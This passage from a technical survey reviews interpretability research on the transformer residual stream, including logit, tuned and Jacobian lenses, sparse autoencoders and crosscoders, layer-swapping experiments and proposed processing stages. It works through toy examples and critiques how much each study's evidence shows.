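Ashkboos and colleagues used rotations to make models smaller. They ran sample text through a model and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states are largest on average. They then rotated the stream so that these directions came first and deleted the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, which reduced performance only slightly.

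They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model. However, the main directions at different depths did not line up, so they chose a separate rotation for each sublayer. This required an extra matrix on the skip path, to convert the old state from one set of coordinates to the next. For column vectors the matrix is

Q(l+1) Q(l)ᵀ

where Q(l) is the rotation before sublayer l and Q(l+1) the one after it. In the example above, if the old state is still unrotated and the update has had a quarter turn, the extra matrix turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3). The sum is then (−5.70, 3), as it should be. The engineer cannot fold this matrix into the existing weights, because the skip path has none, so it adds some computation at every sublayer.

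With 25% slicing, perplexity rose from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama 2 70B and from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT-66B. Slicing also makes the skip path lossy. The extra matrices only rotate the state until coordinates are deleted. After that, later layers can't recover anything in a deleted direction, even if a later rotation would have kept that direction.

The misalignment that Ashkboos and colleagues found is evidence that states at different depths fill the shared space differently, but it is weaker evidence that layers use different codes. The main directions could shift because later layers write more strongly along some of them, while each variable stays where it was. The size of the states along a direction is also an imperfect guide to how much the model uses that direction. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, held the size of the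 error in the states fixed and varied only its direction. Errors in directions they estimated to be more sensitive generally caused a larger KL divergence. They then used both size and sensitivity to choose which directions to remove. At 30% pruning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached a perplexity of 30.1 with their method and 57.2 with SliceGPT, compared with 11.8 for the full model.

### Meaning at the two ends

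The architecture ties states to tokens only at the start and end of the stack, through the embedding and the unembedding, and even these two codes can differ. Elhage and colleagues analysed them together and found some dimensions that both used and others that only one used.

Training shapes the states between the two ends only through their effect on the final prediction. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture therefore gives no reason to treat a middle state as an early version of the output. Applying the unembedding to a middle state may work well, but only experiments can show whether it does, and in practice such readings drift with depth.

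Layers that share a coordinate system can still use different codes, because a layer can erase a variable and rewrite it elsewhere. Suppose the state is (s, 0), where s is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. A layer that adds (−s, s) changes the state to (0, s). A researcher who measures only the first coordinate can tell whether the noun is plural before this layer but not after it. More generally, the skip path in principle allows a layer to replace h with any new state f(h), as long as its sublayers can compute the difference f(h) − h.

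Moving variables to new coordinates between layers uses MLP capacity. Copying one coordinate takes two ReLU neurons, so moving an entire state of d numbers would take 2d neurons, half of those in an MLP of the usual size, even before any correction for normalization. Leaving a variable in place uses no neurons. This favors stable codes during training but doesn't require them, since each layer has its own weights and can adapt to whatever code the previous layers produce. A model that reused the same weights at several depths would be more constrained.

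### Coordinates that stand out

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the rest. This is unexpected if the coordinate system is arbitrary, because a typical feature should then be spread over many coordinates. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 numbers. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in a batch of 131,072 tokens.

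They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how often extreme values occur. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the entries of a state should be roughly normally distributed if features point in random directions. The kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same states.

Layer normalization was one possible cause of the extreme values, because it treats coordinates separately. The researchers trained a model with a version that has a single gain for all coordinates and subtracts no mean, but the extreme values remained. Rounding error was another possible cause, but rotating all of this model's weights after training changed its loss by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

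They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers. In one, every sublayer used the same rotation, and the extreme values appeared in the sublayers' coordinates but not in the stream's. In the other, every read and write had a different rotation, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one. The special coordinates therefore seem to arise when many layers compute in the same coordinates, but the model does not need them.

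The researchers provisionally attributed the extreme values to the remaining possible cause, Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales the change to each weight by that weight's own history of gradients, so its results depend on the coordinates. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme values in a model with 12 million parameters. They did not occur when the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling.

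*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the problem changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result only by rounding error. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs did not affect Adam. On average, the rotation made Adam's results neither better nor worse.

Special coordinates are a regularity in the format of the state, but they are far from being a content type, because the architecture doesn't even fix how the coordinates are numbered. Sweeney notes that coordinate 17 in one model can correspond to the negative of coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same function. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely keep its coordinates, but between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Sweeney found stable matches for only 0.5% to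 3.1% of coordinates.

### Continuity from one layer to the next

Single coordinates also change gradually with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the state at the last token of 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, before and after each sublayer. They correlated the value of each of the 4,096 coordinates before a sublayer with its value after. The correlations were mostly above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and increased with depth. They were higher across attention sublayers than across MLPs, so attention changed the state less.

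Fernando and Guitchounts considered this continuity surprising, since the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. But the skip path alone would produce it. Suppose an update is uncorrelated with the old value of a coordinate, and r is the ratio of their standard deviations. The correlation between the old and new values is then

1 / √(1 + r²)

which is 0.8 when r is 0.75. Even an update three quarters as variable as the old value would leave a correlation that high. The formula holds for any direction in the stream, so the result does not show that the model's own coordinates are special. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would test this, but Fernando and Guitchounts did not report one for the correlations.

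They also estimated mutual information, which measures both linear and nonlinear dependence, and found that it fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They interpret this as a fundamental change in how the model processes information. But for normally distributed values, mutual information rises with correlation, so either the distribution changes shape in these layers or the growing size of the activations affects the estimate.

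States can also change a lot over the whole stack even when neighbouring states are highly correlated. Llama 3.1 8B has 64 recorded states per token, so there are 63 steps between them. If each step had a correlation of 0.95 and every update were uncorrelated with everything before it, the first and last states would have a correlation of 0.95⁶³, or about 0.04.

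## Whether one way of reading the stream works at every depth

If every boundary had the same content type, a single decoder could read the state at all of them. Each model's unembedding already decodes the final state, so researchers can test for a common format by applying it to earlier states.

### The logit lens

Researchers call this technique the logit lens. If h is the state at some boundary and U is the unembedding matrix,

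LogitLens(h) = softmax(U Norm(h))

where Norm is the model's final normalization. This amounts to setting the updates of the remaining layers to zero. When the technique first appeared in 2020, its readings of GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction.

In the two-layer example, which has no normalization, the states were (2, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 2). The logit lens gives token A probabilities of 73%, 50% and 95% at these states. Layer 0 appears to make A less likely, even though its update causes layer 1 to raise A's score by 3.

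The early success with GPT-2 did not carry over to several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens readings of GPT-Neo-2.7B made little sense before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. They also averaged the readings over many texts and compared the result with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the logit lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits.

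Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested the logit lens on newer models. They used models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The prompts were short family stories ending in phrases like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the answer was one of 14 words for relatives. In every model, the lens gave these 14 words a very high total probability from around two thirds of the way through the stack, though the exact depth varied between families.

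In almost all the models, this probability then fell in the last few layers. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model's later training used a different prompt format. For this task, the unembedding could read the answer well before the end, but the last layers changed the prediction rather than only sharpening it.

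### The tuned lens

The tuned lens first applies a linear map and a constant shift, both specific to the layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

Belrose and colleagues call the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ the layer's translator. They trained each translator to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's reading, leaving the model unchanged. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families they tested, and much less bias towards particular tokens.

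*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens of text. The table shows how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token.

| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

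After layer 6, the translator raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but leaves it 20 points below the model's final accuracy. If the remaining layers only moved a finished prediction into new coordinates, a linear map should have closed nearly all of that gap. Most of the gap must come from computation the remaining layers have yet to do, or from an encoding that no linear map can decode.

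The tuned lens does not always improve on the logit lens. In an exploratory check with 100 prompts and one random seed, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that switching to a tuned lens affected its results. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses on language models that receive images as a series of visual tokens. The share of interpretable readings was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens in one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lower in the other three. One possible reason is that a tuned lens learns to match the final prediction, which may have little to do with the part of the image at that position.

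Readings from early layers need particular care because they may reflect the lens rather than the model. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final prediction. In about 80% of these cases, the model's final prediction was a different token. Gupta and colleagues describe the early readings as statistical guesses that later layers refine, and they report ablations of the lens in support. But even if a translator could extract nothing useful from the state, training could still reduce its KL divergence by setting bₗ to reproduce the overall frequencies of tokens.

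### What a successful linear map implies

A translator that works well could mean that an earlier layer holds the same content as the final state in different coordinates. It could also mean that the translator does some of the later layers' work. In the two-layer example, the following translator reproduces the final state from the state (x, y) after layer 0:

(x, y) → (x + 3y − 3, y)

The translator maps (2, 2) to (5, 2), which gives A the correct probability of 95%, and it is exact whenever y is at least 1. But layer 1 calculated something new from y and added it to x, rather than re-encoding either one, and the translator did the same calculation in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from the developers of the Jacobian lens, a related method, that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" of intermediate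 representations.

The translator's matrix is also an unreliable record of how the coordinates changed. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained ordinary translators for GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, and others that could differ from the identity matrix only by a rank-64 matrix. At the final layer, the restricted translator's KL divergence was within 7% of the ordinary one's. But cutting the ordinary translator down to rank 64 after training raised its KL divergence by 54%, so the restricted translator was not just a compressed version of it. Two quite different matrices can give nearly the same readings because they only have to agree on states that occur and on differences that affect the prediction. The match was worse in early layers, and at layer 0 the two lenses gave the same top token only 56.7% of the time.

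A decoder might also pick up information that the model never uses. Training the decoder on the model's own predictions instead of human labels reduces this risk, and interventions can test for it directly. Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's reading by replacing the state's value along a direction with its average and measuring the change. They then made the same replacement in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

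A direction could affect both the lens's reading and the model's prediction, but in different ways, for example by making "dog" more likely in the reading and less likely in the prediction. To check this in Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and swapped in the values from another text. The resulting changes in the reading and the prediction agreed more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

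Gupta and colleagues checked the depth indicated by the tuned lens with a patching experiment that did not use the lens. They took the state at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The change came at around the depth where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

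These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens reads content that the model uses, but they don't distinguish re-encoding from further calculation. In the two-layer example, changing y after layer 0 has the same effect on the translator's reading as on the model's prediction, so the translator would pass both of Belrose and colleagues' tests. Researchers have to follow individual features from layer to layer to tell the two apart.

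### One direction for all layers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of features from a model's states without labels. It turns a state h into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one state, and then reconstructs the state from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

reconstruction of h = Dz + c

An autoencoder is usually trained on states from a single layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one on the states from all layers of a model, treating each state as a separate example. Each latent's direction is a column of the shared matrix D, so it is the same at every depth. If features persisted in a fixed direction, a latent should become active at one layer and stay active in all later layers.

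Lawson and colleagues found that a latent was usually active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer differed between tokens. They measured this with the variance of the layer number at which a latent was active. If a latent is active only at layer 2 for half its tokens and only at layer 8 for the other half, the variance is 9 over all its tokens but 0 for any single token.

In the main experiments, on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the variance in depth for a single latent over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents. For a single token, the latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The same direction was therefore used at very different depths, but rarely at many depths for the same token.

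One explanation is that features rotate as they pass through the layers, so that one latent switches off and another takes over. Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying tuned-lens translators to the states before passing them to the autoencoder. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The translators were trained to match predictions, so they may not have aligned every feature.

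The autoencoder's design may also make features seem to vanish. It kept only the 32 strongest latents for each state, so a latent could drop out because others had become stronger, even if its feature was still in the stream.

Another approach is to train a separate autoencoder for each layer and match latents across layers when their directions have high cosine similarity. But two latents can have similar directions without one causing the other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) compares this matching with a direct measurement of an MLP's effect. It encodes the state after a layer with and without the MLP's output, and takes the difference in each latent's activation.

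### A separate direction for each layer

A crosscoder computes one list of latents from the states of all layers together, and gives each latent a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b)

reconstruction of hₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

where hₗ is the state at layer l. A latent then stands for something that occurs on the same tokens at different layers, whatever its direction at each of them. The length of a latent's direction in Dₗ indicates how strongly it contributes to the reconstruction of layer l.

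Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. In a random sample of 50 features, most were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it. Some faded suddenly, while many remained fairly strong across most or all of the layers. The directions of most features were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. These are preliminary descriptions of samples and don't establish how many features persist, rotate, appear or vanish.

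Lindsey and colleagues used another crosscoder to compare the state before an MLP with the MLP's output. The crosscoder's features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. For features present in both, the direction before the MLP and the direction in its output were positively but only weakly correlated on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features along a new direction without otherwise changing them.

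This kind of rotation can leave a feature's original encoding intact. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0), and an MLP adds (0, 1) whenever the feature is present. The feature's direction in the stream is now (1, 1), 45 degrees from the original. But the first number is still 1, so apart from the effect of normalization, a later layer that uses only that number gets the same value as before. A feature's direction can therefore drift without later layers needing a new way to read it.

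### Why crosscoders can overstate persistence

Barez and colleagues present crosscoders as a way to distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. However, the length of a latent's direction at a layer is weak evidence that its feature is present there. The crosscoder reconstructs every layer from the same latents. Because the states at different layers are correlated, a latent that the crosscoder detects from the layer 4 state alone can still help predict the state at layer 6, so training gives it a long direction at layer 6 too.

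Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this gap with two scores. Norm coherence is the sum of the lengths of a latent's directions at all layers, divided by the longest length. Functional coherence applies the same formula to the relative changes in the latent's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of each layer's state in turn. With eight layers, both scores range from 1 to 8. A latent with equally long directions at all layers has a norm coherence of 8. If zeroing layer 4's state switches the latent off and zeroing any other layer's state changes its activation by 10%, its functional coherence is 1.7.

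Crosscoders were trained on eight layers from the middle of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, while average functional coherence was about 2. Norm coherence alone would suggest that nearly every feature spanned all eight layers.

Functional coherence is biased in the other direction. A crosscoder can detect a feature from one layer and ignore the others, even if the feature is just as easy to find in them. The score of 2 therefore describes the layers the crosscoder relies on, not the layers where the feature is present.

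Demou and colleagues also trained a modified crosscoder that shared structure between layers, randomly leaving out layers during training. This roughly doubled functional coherence. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0 despite a norm coherence of 5.8. Training with missing layers favors latents that draw on many layers, so the results can't give an unbiased estimate of how many features persist. They do show that information about some meaningful categories was available through most of the middle layers.

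### How far a reading carries

A decoder trained at one depth would work equally well at any other if all boundaries shared a format, but would fail at the next boundary if each layer set its own. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying the decoder trained for each layer to the other layers. The loss was only slightly higher at nearby layers, and it rose as the states became less similar in the directions along which they varied most. This similarity fell smoothly with depth once they removed two extreme dimensions that appeared at layer 4.

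These results best fit a format that changes gradually from layer to layer. The skip connection explains some of the agreement between neighbouring layers, but a layer could still re-encode everything, and Pythia 12B's layers evidently do not.

Crosscoder experiments by Lindsey and colleagues also point to gradual change. The researchers restricted each feature to a window of consecutive layers and varied the window's length from one layer to all 18. The crosscoder's loss changed at a fairly even rate, with no length beyond which longer windows clearly helped less. Features therefore seem to last for very different numbers of layers. If most had lasted for a stage of, say, six layers and then disappeared together, windows longer than that should have added little.

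A content type for a trained transformer would therefore have to specify the depth as well as the variables and their codes. A direction that works at one boundary is a reasonable first guess a few layers later, but over longer distances researchers need to retest its accuracy and its effect on the model's predictions.

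## Whether layers group into stages with boundaries

The idea that transformers process text in stages predates today's large language models. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained small classifiers on the states of BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words. The classifiers needed higher layers to identify sentence structure than to identify parts of speech, and higher layers still to tell which expressions referred to the same person or thing. Older language software ran separate programs in much the same order. The paper also noted that BERT could revise a low-level decision after processing more of the meaning. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not firmly support a separation by layer.

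Two newer proposals concern models that predict the next token. One divides the stack into four stages and the other into three regions.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn. They also swapped each pair of adjacent layers, so that layer 6, for example, ran before layer 5. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

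When Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers, the altered models retained 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured as the share of tokens for which the top prediction matched the unaltered model's. This range cannot cover every layer, because deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

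The two-layer example shows why order can matter. If layer 1 runs first, it adds nothing, because the second number is not yet above 1. Layer 0 then changes the state from (2, 1) to (2, 2), and the probability of A is 50%. Deleting layer 0 gave 73%, so here the wrong order does more harm than a missing layer. In the middle of the trained models, however, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers' operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order.

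If neighbouring layers commute, they are not successive steps in a process, but they could still belong to one long stage whose layers do similar work in parallel. Lad and colleagues used CKA to compare the states after each layer with those after every other layer. They found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar states, which supports such groupings.

Deleting and swapping layers only separated the two ends of the stack from a robust middle. If one stage passed its result to the next at a boundary within the middle, swapping the two layers on either side of that boundary should have been especially harmful. Lad and colleagues report no such peak, so their argument for four stages relies on other measurements.

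### Four proposed stages

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens, severe damage from deletion |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Classifiers can read word meanings, but the logit lens is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Logit lens approaches the final prediction, prediction neurons appear |
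| Residual sharpening | Removes features and tokens that are no longer useful | Suppression neurons appear, MLP updates grow |

Detokenization is necessary because a long word like "refurbishments" may consist of several tokens. Attention heads in early layers attended mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakened with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that seemed to join the pieces of a word. They gave the model 16-token sequences, some of which ended in a four-token word. At the last token of such a word, the head attended most strongly to the word's first token.

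They also suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, which would explain why the model cannot do without it. They describe its output as a function of the current token alone, which isn't strictly true because its attention heads have access to earlier tokens.

To study the feature engineering stage, researchers trained linear classifiers to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the stack and then fell. At the depths where it peaked, predictions read with the logit lens were still spread over many tokens, so information about meaning was available before the model had settled on a prediction. But the peak shows only where a linear classifier can read the meaning most easily. Earlier layers may have computed it in a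 form that such a classifier cannot use.

From around the midpoint, the logit lens readings steadily became more concentrated on fewer tokens and closer to the final prediction. Lad and colleagues connect this change with two kinds of MLP neuron. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the others, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the model's depth.

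One experiment tested whether these neurons work together by training classifiers to predict from 24 tokens of context whether the next token would end in "-ing". The classifiers used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons, singly or in groups. The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model itself. Groups did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. This is good evidence that the information is spread over several neurons, but it doesn't show that the model combines them as the classifiers do, since the classifiers had a much narrower task than predicting the next token.

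In roughly the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons became less common and suppression neurons outnumbered them. The MLPs' updates also grew towards the end of all 16 models. Lad and colleagues interpret both changes as residual sharpening. The larger updates are weak evidence of sharpening, though, because the residual stream usually grows too, so a late MLP may need a larger update to have the same effect.

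The proportions of these neurons also varied between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the proportions in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence of a change near the midpoint. Lad and colleagues compared the updates that layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL made before and after a swap. In the region they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an update closer to the usual update of the layer it replaced than to its own. After the midpoint, a moved MLP produced much the same update as before the swap, and that update was nearly orthogonal to its neighbours'. The MLPs therefore seem to do overlapping work in the first part of the stack and more specialized work later.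 Attention did not change consistently across the two models. In the second half of the stack, the updates of neighbouring attention sublayers became less alike in Pythia and more alike in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between their stages are approximate and that several stages may occur in a single layer. They also average their measurements over many tokens. If half the tokens switched from one kind of processing to another at layer 10 and half at layer 20, the averages would change gradually, even though each token had a sharp boundary.

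### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) divide the stack of layers into three regions. Most of their results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They read its internal states with a new method, the Jacobian lens.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry shows how much one number in a final state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. The researchers calculated the average

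Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the state at layer l and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final state at the same position or a later one. They averaged over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(U Norm(Jₗh))

In the two-layer example, layer 1 adds 3 × max(0, y − 1) to x. A small increase in y therefore raises the final x by three times as much when y is above 1 and has no effect on x when y is below 1. Suppose y is above 1 in a third of the texts used for averaging. On average, the final x then rises by as much as y does, so the Jacobian lens maps (2, 2) to (4, 2) and gives A a probability of 88%. The logit lens gave 50% at this state, and the model's final probability was 95%. The Jacobian lens includes the average effect of y on A, whether or not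 that effect occurs in the current text.

Because the average includes later positions, the readings show words that a state makes the model more likely to say at some point, not just next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At one token of the copied text, the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers to the next piece of the word Claude was copying.

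The tuned lens tends to miss such intermediate results. On a question that required Claude to identify Mars before naming its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On such questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions for it. The Jacobian lens therefore seems to find directions that the model uses.

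The comparison also casts doubt on the tuned lens's readings of early layers. In the first third of Claude, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its constant shift, its readings nearly matched the logit lens's. Its better predictions at those depths came from the shift, which is the same for every input.

### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers analysed 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way through the stack. They call the layers from about 38 to 92 the workspace. The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain shares a small selection of its information among many specialized processes. They call the layers before the workspace sensory and those after it motor.

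The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare how these directions are arranged in different layers, and found three blocks of layers: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle and a short end. They then tracked four other statistics across the layers.

| Statistic | Before the workspace | In the workspace | In the last few layers |
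|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens predicts the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens's scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often nearby positions share a top token, compared with chance | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens's directions occupy | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. A value near zero means the lens's scores look like random noise, and a high value means a few tokens stand out. If nearby positions share a top token, the state probably holds information about the wider context, such as the topic, and not just the current word.

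All four statistics changed at similar depths, but they are not independent evidence because they all use the same lens. The lens approximates all the later layers with one averaged matrix, and this approximation may be least accurate in early layers, where it replaces the most layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the early layers may contain concepts that their lens cannot detect. They also say that some models have a more gradual transition, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the main ones, and that analysing only some of the layers makes the transition look sharper than it is. They chose the boundary near layer 92 after looking at the statistics, and have no principled definition of the difference between a workspace state and a motor state.

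### Blended country names

One experiment tested the boundary at layer 38 without using the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country name, and replaced the embedding of the name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The model receives country B if α is 0, country A if α is 1, and an equal mixture if α is 0.5. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the state at that position lay on the line from the state for B to the state for A. If these states are h_B and h_A, the position of a state h is

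(h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

which is 0 for B and 1 for A.

In early layers, this position roughly followed the mixture, so 60% of country A would give a value of about 0.6. From about layer 38 on, it was close to either 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at some value of α. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle- and late-layer states for any single sentence tended to be close to one country or the other.

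The experiment was partly a response to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote that the first draft did not show the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that their theory predicts. They suggested giving the model evidence of varying strength and looking for a threshold. The experiment confirmed their prediction at the depth where the other statistics had already changed. Because the prediction was made in advance, this result is the best evidence for the boundary at layer 38.

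This evidence still comes from one kind of word and an input that ordinary text never produces. It is also stronger evidence that the state switches suddenly as α changes than that this behaviour appears suddenly with depth. For instance, if each layer doubled the steepness of the switch, the switch would be 16 times as steep after four layers, with no boundary between them. The analysed layers were about four percentage points of depth apart, so in a deep model several such doublings could occur between two measurements.

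Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in the same collection that he and his students replicated the study's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The main claim is that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can find. He was less convinced by some of the claims about the structure of the workspace, which he thought might have other explanations or not hold in other models. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the lens than for the boundaries between stages.

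### A small part of the state

The lens's directions account for little of the state, even in the middle region. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of a few of these directions with positive weights. About 25 directions at a time improved the approximation more than random directions would, but the gain over random directions was at most 10% of the variance in the states.

This small part still had a large effect on some tasks. In one experiment, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the item's representation for that of another item. When they swapped only the part that the lens's directions could express, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, adjusted to the same size. A lens built from effects on the model's words should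 do well on a task about naming things, so this result alone doesn't show that the model also reasons with these directions.

In a more direct test, the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text were hardly affected. The middle layers therefore carry at least two kinds of content, which support different tasks.

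The MLPs also respond unusually strongly to the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues passed unit vectors along these directions through the next MLP and divided the length of its output by the typical length for random directions. The ratio was near 1 before the workspace, rose to about 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. It stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that single neurons in the preceding MLP write to. The measurement is made on the model's weights, so it does not depend on the choice of text, although the lens still supplies the directions. The researchers call it a first approximation because an MLP normally receives many features at once and may respond differently to them.

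### Whether the two schemes agree

The table lists the main changes in order of depth, including one from the family-story experiments by Curth and colleagues.

| Change | Approximate depth | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens readings become meaningful and blended names resolve | 38% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Prediction neurons appear and the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction | 50% | 16 open models |
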